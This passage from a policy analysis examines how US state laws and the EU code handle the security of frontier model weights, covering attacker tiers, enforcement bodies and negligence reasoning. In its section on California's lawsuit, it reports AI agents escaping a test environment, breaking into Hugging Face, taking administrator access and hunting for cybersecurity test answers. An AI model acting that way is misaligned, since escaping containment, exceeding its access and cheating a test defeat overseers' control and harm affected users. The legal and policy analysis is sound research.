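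Microsoft argued that the draft would lock in practices that were changing quickly. It wanted "risk-based and outcome-oriented" measures that distinguished between more and less sensitive assets and left the details to technical standards where possible. Its examples included ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, and NIST's catalogues SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, but not SP 800-172, the NIST supplement written for advanced persistent threats.

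An attacker tier is close to what Microsoft asked for, because it sets an outcome, such as "keep out ten professionals with $1 million", and leaves the company free to choose its controls. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved in this direction by setting SL3 as a minimum and turning most of the listed controls into examples. It credits feedback with "substantial changes".

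Microsoft's response to that draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, contains five pages of objections. Microsoft opposes mandatory outside assessors, required qualifications for evaluation staff and the reporting of near misses. It doesn't object to the SL3 minimum or to the rule that providers who foresee state attackers should reach SL4. It mentions the security commitment only in a list of commitments that it says overlap and could be merged.

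The evidence from Microsoft, whose complaint about weight security is on the public register, therefore gives little support to the simple explanation that industry lobbied the tier out of the Code. But this evidence covers only one company, and Microsoft sent the German government two more papers in June, before the final Code appeared.

A second industry paper in the register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, is probably from Google, because the register page that lists it has the same time stamp, to the second, as Lobbyregister's *Google Germany GmbH* (2025). The paper warns of "possibly dangerous rules", arguing, for example, that detailed reports on training infrastructure and energy use would create security vulnerabilities. Like the Chamber's comparison with a bank, this warning is about what companies disclose and doesn't address which attackers they should stop.

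### When it pays to fix a duty in advance

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content legislators fix in advance, from standards, whose content a judge or regulator supplies later. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. (Technical standards usually list exact requirements, so in this sense they are closer to rules.) A requirement to protect against a specified tier of attacker would be a rule, while a requirement for "adequate" protection is a standard.

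In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compared the effort that legal rules and standards require. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to determine the right content beforehand. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to guess what a court would decide, and courts have to decide what it requires in each case. A rule therefore tends to be better when many people often face the same situation, and a standard when situations are rare or differ greatly.

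Frontier AI laws bind perhaps a dozen developers, and that small number favors open wording over a specific attacker tier. But each developer makes security decisions all year, and each guess about what the law requires is expensive. As an invented example, if ten developers each spend $500,000 a year on lawyers and consultants to find out what "adequate" requires, and one dispute costs $5 million to settle, the open wording costs $30 million over five years. A tier would have to be very expensive to write before open wording became cheaper, and RAND set out its whole scale in one report.

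Kaplow also noted that a standard can turn into something like a rule once a court has applied it, because others can then look up the answer. That requires court cases, but known leaks of leading models are rare, and a company that never detects a theft will never end up in court over it, so an open-ended security duty could stay vague for many years.

Differences between models also don't decide the choice in favour of a standard, because a rule can be as detailed as legislators want. Kaplow treated how detailed a law is as a separate question from when it gets its content. A statute could require SL2 for one class of model, SL3 for a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks, and SL4 for something more dangerous.

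The best argument for waiting is that people learn more over time. RAND's own experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5 but not about SL3, so a legislature that wrote either of the higher levels into law in 2024 would have been taking sides. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours setting a required security level against criminals and insiders now and leaving defence against intelligence services to later judgment. The EU Code roughly does this by giving figures for non-state attackers but not for states, while the American laws set no level for either.

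### Inferred: a tier would soon be out of date

Legislators wrote numbers into these bills that were likely to become outdated faster than an attacker tier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless, and that testing them might make no sense in five years if models a thousand times larger existed. The bill therefore let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold by regulation from 2027. It could have given the Division the same power over an attacker tier. RAND's attacker classes were the same in 2026 as in 2024.

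AI models now complicate tiers based on human skill. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models broke into this simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and started with extra access because of a setup error. But the newer model's median cost was $168, within the $1,000 that RAND's amateur attacker can spend.

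RAND's definition of SL3 can still apply when attackers use AI, because software that does the work of ten professionals counts as ten professionals. But the label linking SL3 to organised crime may become outdated. If a lone criminal can buy the equivalent of such a team, SL3 describes many more thieves than it did in 2024. A legislature may have chosen SL3 to keep out organised crime, but it would have become the minimum needed to keep out almost anyone.

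The EU's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) uses the state of the art as a reference point, which can change without an amendment. But the state of the art reflects what defenders do, and attackers may improve faster.

An attacker tier can go out of date, which is a reason to make it easy to update, but that was politically difficult in California. The Chamber's coalition objected when a draft of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, partly because it did not want bodies without expertise in the subject to change the law's scope. The final law leaves such changes to the Legislature. A tier that only the Legislature could revise would have been slower to adapt, so once legislators had ruled out delegation, the risk of an outdated tier had some force as a reason to leave it out.

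### Inferred: espionage is a matter for national governments

California has no intelligence service to tell it what foreign governments' hackers can do, and counter-espionage is a federal job. OpenAI made a version of this argument against SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, saying the federal government, not individual states, should deal with the national security risks of frontier AI.

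Newsom vetoed the bill, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes him as disagreeing with those who say California has no role in "regulating potential national security implications" of AI. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute as an example of evidence-based work, not as a reason for the state to stay out.

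California's legislators also considered foreign states, but as users of AI. The committee's analysis of SB 53 warns that state-sponsored attackers could use AI against power grids and other infrastructure. It doesn't discuss the risk that they would steal a model, although a stolen model would be especially useful to them because the developer could no longer monitor its use. This looks more like an oversight than a decision to leave espionage to the federal government.

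The explanation is more convincing for the EU. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. A code written for the European Commission therefore has a stronger legal basis for measures to stop criminals than for measures to withstand a foreign intelligence service. That would explain why the final text kept the figures for non-state attackers in its glossary but dropped the SL4 rule for state attackers. This limit on EU powers may be one of the unexplained "legal constraints" that the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned, although the third draft had included the SL4 rule.

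### Inferred: a tier would help thieves or ask too much

A thief could use a published attacker tier to estimate where protection ends. The NRC keeps the exact figures in its design basis threat secret for this reason. But an intelligence service can already learn that private companies struggle to stop it, since RAND published that conclusion in 2024. The thief who would benefit most is one choosing between companies, and a single tier for the whole industry wouldn't help him choose. The separate frameworks that SB 53 requires could help him more, since he can compare them and pick the company that describes the weakest practices.

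No company could meet SL5, the top tier, but that objection doesn't apply to SL3. Legislators could have picked any level, though each would have been politically hard to defend. A senator who writes SL3 into a bill has to explain why the state accepts that a foreign intelligence service could probably steal the model, while one who writes SL5 has to explain why the state demands the impossible. The word "reasonable" lets both avoid the question. This may be the most important point that opponents of a tier could have relied on, if there had been any.

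### Inferred: general wording wins votes

The vote counts give little evidence that mentioning attackers loses a bill support. In May 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, with a clause that mentioned advanced persistent threats and the theft of weights. By August the margin had shrunk to 30 to 9, although the clause had become more flexible while still mentioning advanced persistent threats. The New York Senate passed the first text of the RAISE Act, which mentioned "sophisticated actors", by 58 to 1.

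In these votes, legislators were willing to mention strong attackers as long as the reference did not commit anyone to a definite level of security. No legislature has voted on an attacker tier with figures, so the votes are not evidence of whether one would have passed.

### Inferred: the drafters reused wording that had no tier

The simplest explanation is that the drafters started from existing texts, none of which specified a level of attacker capability. SB 1047's "administrative, technical, and physical" protections echo American health and financial privacy laws of the 1990s, and its definition of an advanced persistent threat follows NIST's. Wiener introduced the clause in February 2024, three months before RAND published its full report on security levels.

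SB 53's clause probably has a different source, a promise that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. They said they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this promise in its analysis of SB 1047 as evidence that the companies had already agreed to similar safeguards. Like the promise, SB 53 refers to "unreleased model weights", covers insiders (through the phrase "internal or external parties"), and doesn't specify an attacker.

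This explanation accounts better than the others for the absence of attacker capability from the committee analyses, since committees don't debate provisions that nobody has proposed. It also better fits the stated preference for turning existing company practice into law. It is weaker for the later texts. By the time California passed SB 53, RAND's scale was more than a year old and the EU's drafters had used it in two public drafts, so California's drafters could easily have found it.

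### The case for putting a tier in the statute

Leaving out attacker capability matters most when the attackers are strongest. On RAND's scale, the attacker's budget grows a thousandfold between SL3 and SL5, and the defender's costs rise with it. A developer that may choose which attackers to plan for has a financial reason to exclude state attackers, and under SB 53 it can do so by leaving them out of its framework. Even Anthropic's voluntary 2025 standard excluded insiders working for a state. Yet a hostile state is the attacker most likely to have the computers, staff and motive to use a stolen model against the public.

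Leaving the choice to each company also penalises the most careful one. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One reaches SL4, so its researchers wait for approvals, work through restrictive software and move data slowly. The other stays at SL2 and develops its next model faster. Both comply with SB 53. A foreign intelligence service that wants the technology steals it from the second company, so the first company's precautions have protected its own business but hardly the public. The public is only as well protected from such theft as the weakest of several comparable developers. No company can fix that alone, but a common minimum could, at least among the companies the law covers.

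The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a broader version of this argument about SB 53. It objects that the law does not require a company's measures to be sufficient, so a large company could write that it does essentially nothing about a catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company can also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing an updated policy. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". ARI preferred the first text of the RAISE Act, which would have let New York act against a company whose protections were unreasonable.

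ARI doesn't discuss attacker tiers, and a duty of reasonable protection, as in that text, would still not have specified which attackers companies must defend against. Its proposal for a federal law comes closer to solving the problem. Congress would authorise an agency to start formal standard-setting, draw minimum measures from the best industry practices and enforce them. An agency with that power could adopt SL3, study how attacks change and raise the level without a new statute, much as the NRC does for nuclear sites.

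Opponents of a statutory tier can reasonably reply that a minimum tends to become a maximum. If the law requires SL3, a company's finance department will ask why it should pay for SL4. Legislators could keep the word "appropriate" alongside the tier, so that a company with an exceptionally dangerous model could still break the law even if it met SL3. That would bring back some of the uncertainty the tier was meant to remove, but only above the minimum, and a developer below SL3 could not argue that it had complied.

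A state tier also cannot cover every developer. A laboratory in another country may have a comparable model and worse security, and anyone can download an open-weight model without stealing it. This objection is weaker while American companies are months ahead of their rivals, because most of the models worth stealing then belong to companies that American law can reach.

Checking compliance is the harder problem. A company can claim SL3 as easily as it can claim "appropriate" security, and California has nobody who attacks developers' networks to test such claims. Without these tests, a tier would mainly help after a theft, when investigators could compare what the thief did with what the law required the company to withstand. That would still improve on the present laws, under which a developer that never specified an attacker can argue that it was not preparing for the one that robbed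 it.

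## Who decides whether protection was good enough

None of the four laws specifies what level of attacker to defend against, so the meaning of each security duty depends a good deal on who applies it. Judges make the final decision, but few security disputes reach them. Auditors, attorneys general, a new office in New York and the EU's AI Office may each assess whether security was adequate before then, and they differ widely in what they can see and demand.

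### Auditors

SB 1047 would have given auditors the largest role. The text reprinted in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required every developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and signed a report assessing the developer's compliance with all its safety duties, including the cybersecurity clause. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full report on request.

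California's Government Operations Agency had to issue binding rules for these audits by 2027. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, had to approve them. The rules were meant to make the auditing process independent and effective, so they could have specified how auditors test a network but probably not which attackers the developer had to stop. If the agency had suggested an attacker tier in its separate, non-binding safety guidance, auditors would probably have used it because they had no other benchmark.

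SB 53 and the final RAISE Act don't require an audit. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. When it releases a model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, and it may lawfully say they weren't involved at all. Securing model weights arguably counts as a mitigation, because both laws define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "storage" of a model. A developer could therefore include the results of an outside firm's test attack on its network in these disclosures, but neither law requires such a test.

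Auditors in Illinois, who start work under SB 315 in 2027, can certify some security measures without an attacker standard. Accountants may attest to a company's statements only against suitable criteria, which must be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. "Two people approve every access to the weights" meets that test, but "reasonable protection against sophisticated actors" doesn't, because two competent auditors could examine the same network and disagree about whether it was protected well enough.

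Even a measurable promise gives limited assurance. Suppose a company's logs show 4,000 accesses to its model weights in a year, and an auditor checks 60 of them at random and finds two approvals for each. If 5% of all accesses had lacked approval, the chance of a clean sample would have been less than one in twenty (0.95^60 is about 0.046). The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% were improper. That may be good enough for expense claims, but it leaves room for almost 200 improper accesses, and one is enough to steal the weights.

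Software could check all 4,000 log entries, but it would miss any access that the logs didn't record. A careless employee leaves a log entry, but a skilled intruder may alter the log. If the law doesn't specify which attackers to protect against, the auditor doesn't know whether to test the logs against tampering.

A simulated attack has a similar limit. If five testers spend two weeks trying to copy the weights and fail, the auditor can certify only that this team failed. Their test took ten person-weeks, while RAND's SL3 attacker, ten professionals working for several months, would spend about 130 person-weeks in three months. The test result is therefore weak evidence of SL3 security, and an auditor who called the network "adequately protected" on that basis would be setting the attacker standard that the legislature left out.

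The other constraint is the supply of competent assessors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on government bodies to verify their claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Verification is weak for security because SB 53 doesn't give any agency the right to inspect a developer's systems.

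### Attorneys general

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under either law, except under New York's registration rules. Both laws (California's as reprinted by AGORA) make a large developer liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Neither lists inadequate security as a ground, so an attorney general who thinks a developer's protection is too weak has to find a breach of the framework or a deficient document.

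Customers, competitors and people harmed by a stolen model cannot sue under these laws. The New York State Senate's final RAISE text expressly creates no private right of action, and only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty under SB 53. But both laws preserve remedies under other legislation. In California, a person who has lost money may sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats the breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. A court would have to decide whether SB 53 can support such a claim.

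SB 53 does give one group a right to sue. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation of the law to the attorney general. An employee who shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, can win unless the company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This protection matters for security because an engineer can see a copy of the weights outside the approved system that an outsider cannot. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision of its own.

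Incident reports are a much poorer source of evidence. Both laws count unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and study it for years without triggering a report on that ground. The attorney general might first hear of the theft from an employee or a journalist.

### What redactions hide

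Nobody in either state approves a developer's redactions in advance. An attorney general who thinks a company has redacted too much has to argue in court that the remaining text does not comply, without having read the redacted part.

SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the full protocol. SB 53 doesn't, so an attorney general has to try a subpoena or ask a court to order disclosure during a lawsuit. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text for five years, which may be too short if a theft is discovered only after a rival's model starts to resemble the stolen one.

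A developer might also redact the kind of attacker it plans to defend against, though concern about helping thieves hardly justifies hiding a general security level such as SL3.

### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 shows how an attorney general can act when no statute sets a level of security. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

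California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

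The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance law as the basis of the suit, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides for a penalty, whereas the Attorney General wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and some of the allegations resemble such a breach. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and by July its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 makes binding, had been public for two months.

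The suit concerns agents that broke out, but it is also relevant to the theft of model weights. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's internal infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems, the same access a person trying to steal weights would look for.

The complaint argues from what OpenAI knew, so it doesn't need an attacker tier. It alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed their safeguards for the tests, and missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The same argument would work against a developer that had ignored alarms about its weights. It would be harder to use against a developer that had a decent system but was breached by a foreign intelligence service, because the two sides would then dispute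 how strong an attacker the developer should have foreseen.

The case also shows how little a state may learn from a subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If subpoenas produced only that after a public breach, the state will probably learn less about weight security at a company with no visible problems.

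OpenAI disputes this account. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has yet assessed either side's account.

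Other states have asked for information too. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 15 states. Only three states have frontier AI laws, so most of the coalition must rely on general consumer protection law or on the company's cooperation.

### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

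The final RAISE Act puts an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. EconoTimes gives its name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The office receives incident reports within 72 hours and regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report, which may recommend changes to any part of the Act. It can therefore propose an attacker tier to the legislature each year, whereas California's annual review covers only three definitions.

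The office might not need the legislature for everything, because Section 1429 authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency.

A rule requiring each developer to state the strongest attacker its practices should stop would fit this power well, because it would be a disclosure requirement and would help implement the duty to describe "in detail" how the company handles the security of its model weights. The office could ask for the statement confidentially to keep it from thieves. But the Act exempts only certain documents, such as incident reports and summaries of internal risks, from the state's freedom of information law. For anything else it had to submit, a developer would need to rely on the general exemptions, such as the one for trade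 secrets.

A rule that every developer must reach SL3 would be much easier to challenge, because the Act sets no required level of protection for the rule to implement. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. One factor the court considered was whether legislators had tried and failed to agree on the subject. With the Act, legislators passed a duty to "appropriately reduce the risk" from sophisticated actors and then repealed it, and a developer's lawyers would start with that history. The office could reply that the Act's opening findings call for "due care" proportional to the foreseeable risks, but findings are a weak basis for a binding minimum.

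Section 1428 bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". A broad reading would also let the office ask about attackers as a condition of doing business. However, the section itself lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, which suggests that legislators had a registration form in mind.

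Governor Hochul seems to expect the state to go beyond disclosure. She said in September that it could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If she meant that the office could do so by rule, she reads its powers more broadly than the text supports, because her own rewrite removed the safeguards duty.

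### The department's rule for banks

The department has had a cybersecurity rule for financial firms, known as Part 500, since 2017. It requires each firm to base its security programme on its own risk assessment, which must include an analysis of threats. It also prescribes some controls, such as multifactor authentication and annual penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the firm's systems. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must sign an annual statement on compliance. Since the department strengthened the rule in 2023, the largest firms have also needed independent audits. Their own auditors may carry these out if they can act independently.

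Part 500 sets no attacker tier either. It makes an open-ended duty easier to enforce by combining the firm's judgement with a few fixed controls and an executive's signature. The department can act on a missing control or a false statement without proving that the whole programme was inadequate. It has reached settlements on this basis, including one with PayPal in 2025.

The rule doesn't bind AI developers as such, because it applies to firms that need authorisation under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws, and the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law. But the new office could use it as a template. A firm covered by Part 500 must update its risk assessment at least once a year, and whenever a change in its business or technology materially alters its risk. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a senior state regulator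 has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can require such an update. The office could ask AI developers whether these launches also require them to reassess the risk to their own weights.

Preparations have sped up since September, when the office made its first full-time hire and the state announced that developers would have to register, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the Act.

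New York is unlikely to have a rule setting an attacker standard when the Act begins to bind developers on 1 January 2027. State agencies normally have to allow 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so one proposed in December 2026 could not take effect before February without emergency procedures. Unless the office uses those procedures, developers will write their first New York frameworks without such a rule.

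The office could also learn from other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential AI safety reports between states. Regulators who compared what a company told New York with what it told California would notice inconsistencies. However, neither state requires developers to report on how well their weight security works.

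### The AI Office

The AI Office starts with much more information, because signatories to the Code of Practice send it Model Reports that name the attackers they plan to defend against. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can also require any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed the Code, to supply documents and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission holds the formal powers and entrusts the work to the AI Office.

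If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting the AI Board. The office can bring in independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

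These evaluations are better suited to testing for dangerous capabilities than to testing security. A tester who sends questions through an interface can find out whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but not whether an administrator could copy its weights onto a disk. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" might cover a test of the servers, but Article 92 describes access to the model, not to the provider's buildings or network. For general-purpose models, the Act does not provide for surprise inspections like those the Commission can carry out in competition cases. The office therefore has to judge weight security largely from documents and from tests the provider has arranged.

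The Commission's power to order changes is also poorly suited to enforcing the security duty. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. To require better security, the Commission would probably use the article's next provision, on measures to reduce risk, which applies only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It could instead restrict, withdraw or recall the model. That would stop the provider from selling a poorly protected model but would not retrieve a stolen copy.

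Providers and regulators may often settle whether protection was good enough before any order. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue with a provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there. A company whose Security Goal looks too low could commit to a higher one, which would give that company a definite attacker standard without setting one for everyone else. The company has a reason to negotiate because the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55.

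The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to show how strictly it reads "adequate". Outsiders may not learn much soon, because Model Reports are confidential and a dialogue can end without a public decision.

The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, a law the Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the AI Act, left the wording of the cybersecurity duty and its August 2026 enforcement date unchanged. It proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and giving the AI Office exclusive supervision of many AI systems whose provider had built the underlying general-purpose model. That supervision would widen the office's contact with the leading developers.

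The Commission could still write a general rule. If it has asked the European standards bodies for a standard and they fail to deliver a suitable one, Article 41 allows it to adopt "common specifications" for the duties of general-purpose model providers, including those in Article 55. A specification could set the level of attacker to defend against. A provider that didn't follow it would have to show that its own measures met the duty at least as well.

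### Staff, intelligence and rules

The table sets the four interpreters side by side.

| | What it can see | Technical staff | Information about attackers | General rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | What the client or the law opens to them; under SB 1047, all relevant unredacted material | Can hire specialist testers | Commercial sources | None |
| Attorneys general | Published documents, whistleblowers' reports and whatever subpoenas yield | California planned to hire technologists; New York has a new AI unit | Companies' data breach notices | None under these laws |
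| New York's office | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and registration data | First full-time hire in September 2026, alongside the department's bank supervisors | Cyber incident reports from financial firms | Yes, though probably not a minimum level of security |
| AI Office | Unredacted Model Reports and answers to information requests | Its own specialists and outside experts | Whatever member states choose to share | Guidance; the Commission can adopt common specifications |

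*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reports that California planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help the attorney general enforce the state's new AI laws. These staff could tell whether a company's access logs match its framework. But judging whether its network would withstand a state-backed attack takes people who understand such attacks, and most of them work for intelligence services or private security firms.

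None of the four has its own intelligence service. New York's department comes closest to having a regular supply of information about real attacks, because financial firms must report serious cyber incidents to it. It probably learns more from these reports about criminals than about spies trying to steal AI models. California's Office of Emergency Services is the best placed in that state. It receives developers' incident reports and houses the state's cybersecurity integration centre, where state and federal agencies share threat information. But SB 53 gives the office no say over developers' security practices, and the attorney general, who can sue over them, has to get this information some other way.

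The regulator's limited information matters most for state attackers. If a company's Security Goal excludes foreign intelligence services, the AI Office can ask the company to justify the exclusion, but it may not know whether such a service is already targeting the company. A national intelligence agency may know, but has no duty to tell the AI Office. Without that information, the AI Office will have to weigh the company's account of the threats it faces against its own general knowledge, and the company is likely to be better informed.

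## How courts read "reasonable" and "appropriate" security

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a developer protected its model weights well enough under any of these laws. SB 1047 never took effect, the final RAISE Act does not apply until January 2027, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but the prominent suits over AI security in California concern what AI agents did, not the theft of weights.

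Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the attorney general sued OpenAI. All three suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law.

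A judge who has to decide a case about stolen weights will probably start from negligence law and from decisions about stolen personal data.

### Weighing a precaution against the loss it prevents

American lawyers usually trace the cost test for negligence to a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a New York pier with five other barges moored outside her. A tug's crew adjusted her ropes and cast off a line to a neighbouring group of barges, and all six drifted away. A tanker's propeller then made a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank. The bargee, who was employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

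In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for the bargee's absence. He reasoned that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). In a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs constantly moved barges, an accident was fairly likely and keeping a man on board was a small burden. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

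SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard would have applied this kind of reasoning to AI developers. Suppose a developer could install hardware that caps how fast data leaves the servers holding its weights. The cap costs $20 million a year, including research delays, and a theft would cause $5 billion of combined harm to the developer and the public. The cap can't rule out theft, so the relevant probability is how much it lowers the yearly chance of theft. All figures here and in the table are invented.

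| Attacker | Yearly chance of theft without the cap | With the cap | Expected loss prevented per year | Negligent to omit the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional opportunists (SL2) | 0.2% | 0.1% | $5 million | No |
| Cybercrime syndicate (SL3) | 2% | 0.5% | $75 million | Yes |
| State service, standard operation (SL4) | 5% | 2% | $150 million | Yes |
| State service, top-priority operation (SL5) | 10% | 9.9% | $5 million | No |

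The developer has to install the cap if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than 0.4 percentage points, which is $20 million divided by $5 billion. The cap achieves little against opportunists, who would nearly always fail without it. It also achieves little against a top-priority state operation, which can corrupt whoever controls the cap or tamper with the hardware before delivery. A court that assumes a stronger attacker therefore doesn't always impose a stricter duty.

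Strictly, a court should add up the benefits against every attacker the developer ought to have foreseen. In this example the total is $235 million, far more than the cap costs. But if the developer persuades the court that it only had to plan for opportunists, the total falls to $5 million and the developer wins. SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats would have made it hard to leave states out of the total, but it would not have established how likely states' operations were to succeed or how much any control would have helped.

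The size of the loss matters as much as the attacker. If a theft would cause $100 billion of harm, the cap is worth installing even if it prevents only one theft in 5,000 years, and all four answers in the table become yes. Plaintiffs can quote developers on the size of the loss. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in the suit that Public Citizen joined, cites Anthropic's amended securities filing, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A developer could reply that such warnings concern AI in general, not the theft of one model.

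With losses this large, the result depends on whether the cap prevents one theft in 5,000 years or one in 50,000, and nobody can measure that. Jurors in California usually decide a simpler question, what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Lawyers can use Hand's test to structure their arguments, but its arithmetic rarely settles a case.

The test does show why a legal duty can demand more than a company would do voluntarily. If only $500 million of the $5 billion loss would fall on the developer, the cap's protection against a syndicate is worth $7.5 million a year to the developer, which would save money by not installing the cap. Negligence law also counts the loss to everyone else.

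Hand also separated the harm the bargee could have prevented from the harm he could not. The tug's crew would have ignored any protest from him about the ropes, so his absence did not cause the barges to drift. But he would have noticed the leak, and two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore recovered its collision damage in full but only two thirds of its loss from the sinking.

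A developer without the cap could use the same argument after a top-priority state operation, since the thieves would have succeeded even with it. The plaintiff might answer that a different missing control, such as an alarm on large transfers, would have interrupted the copying halfway. This question would have mattered under SB 1047, whose civil penalties required harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

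### What other developers do

SB 1047 would have let a developer compare itself with its competitors, but American courts don't treat common practice as a complete defence. In the leading case, two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed the weather reports that would have warned them.

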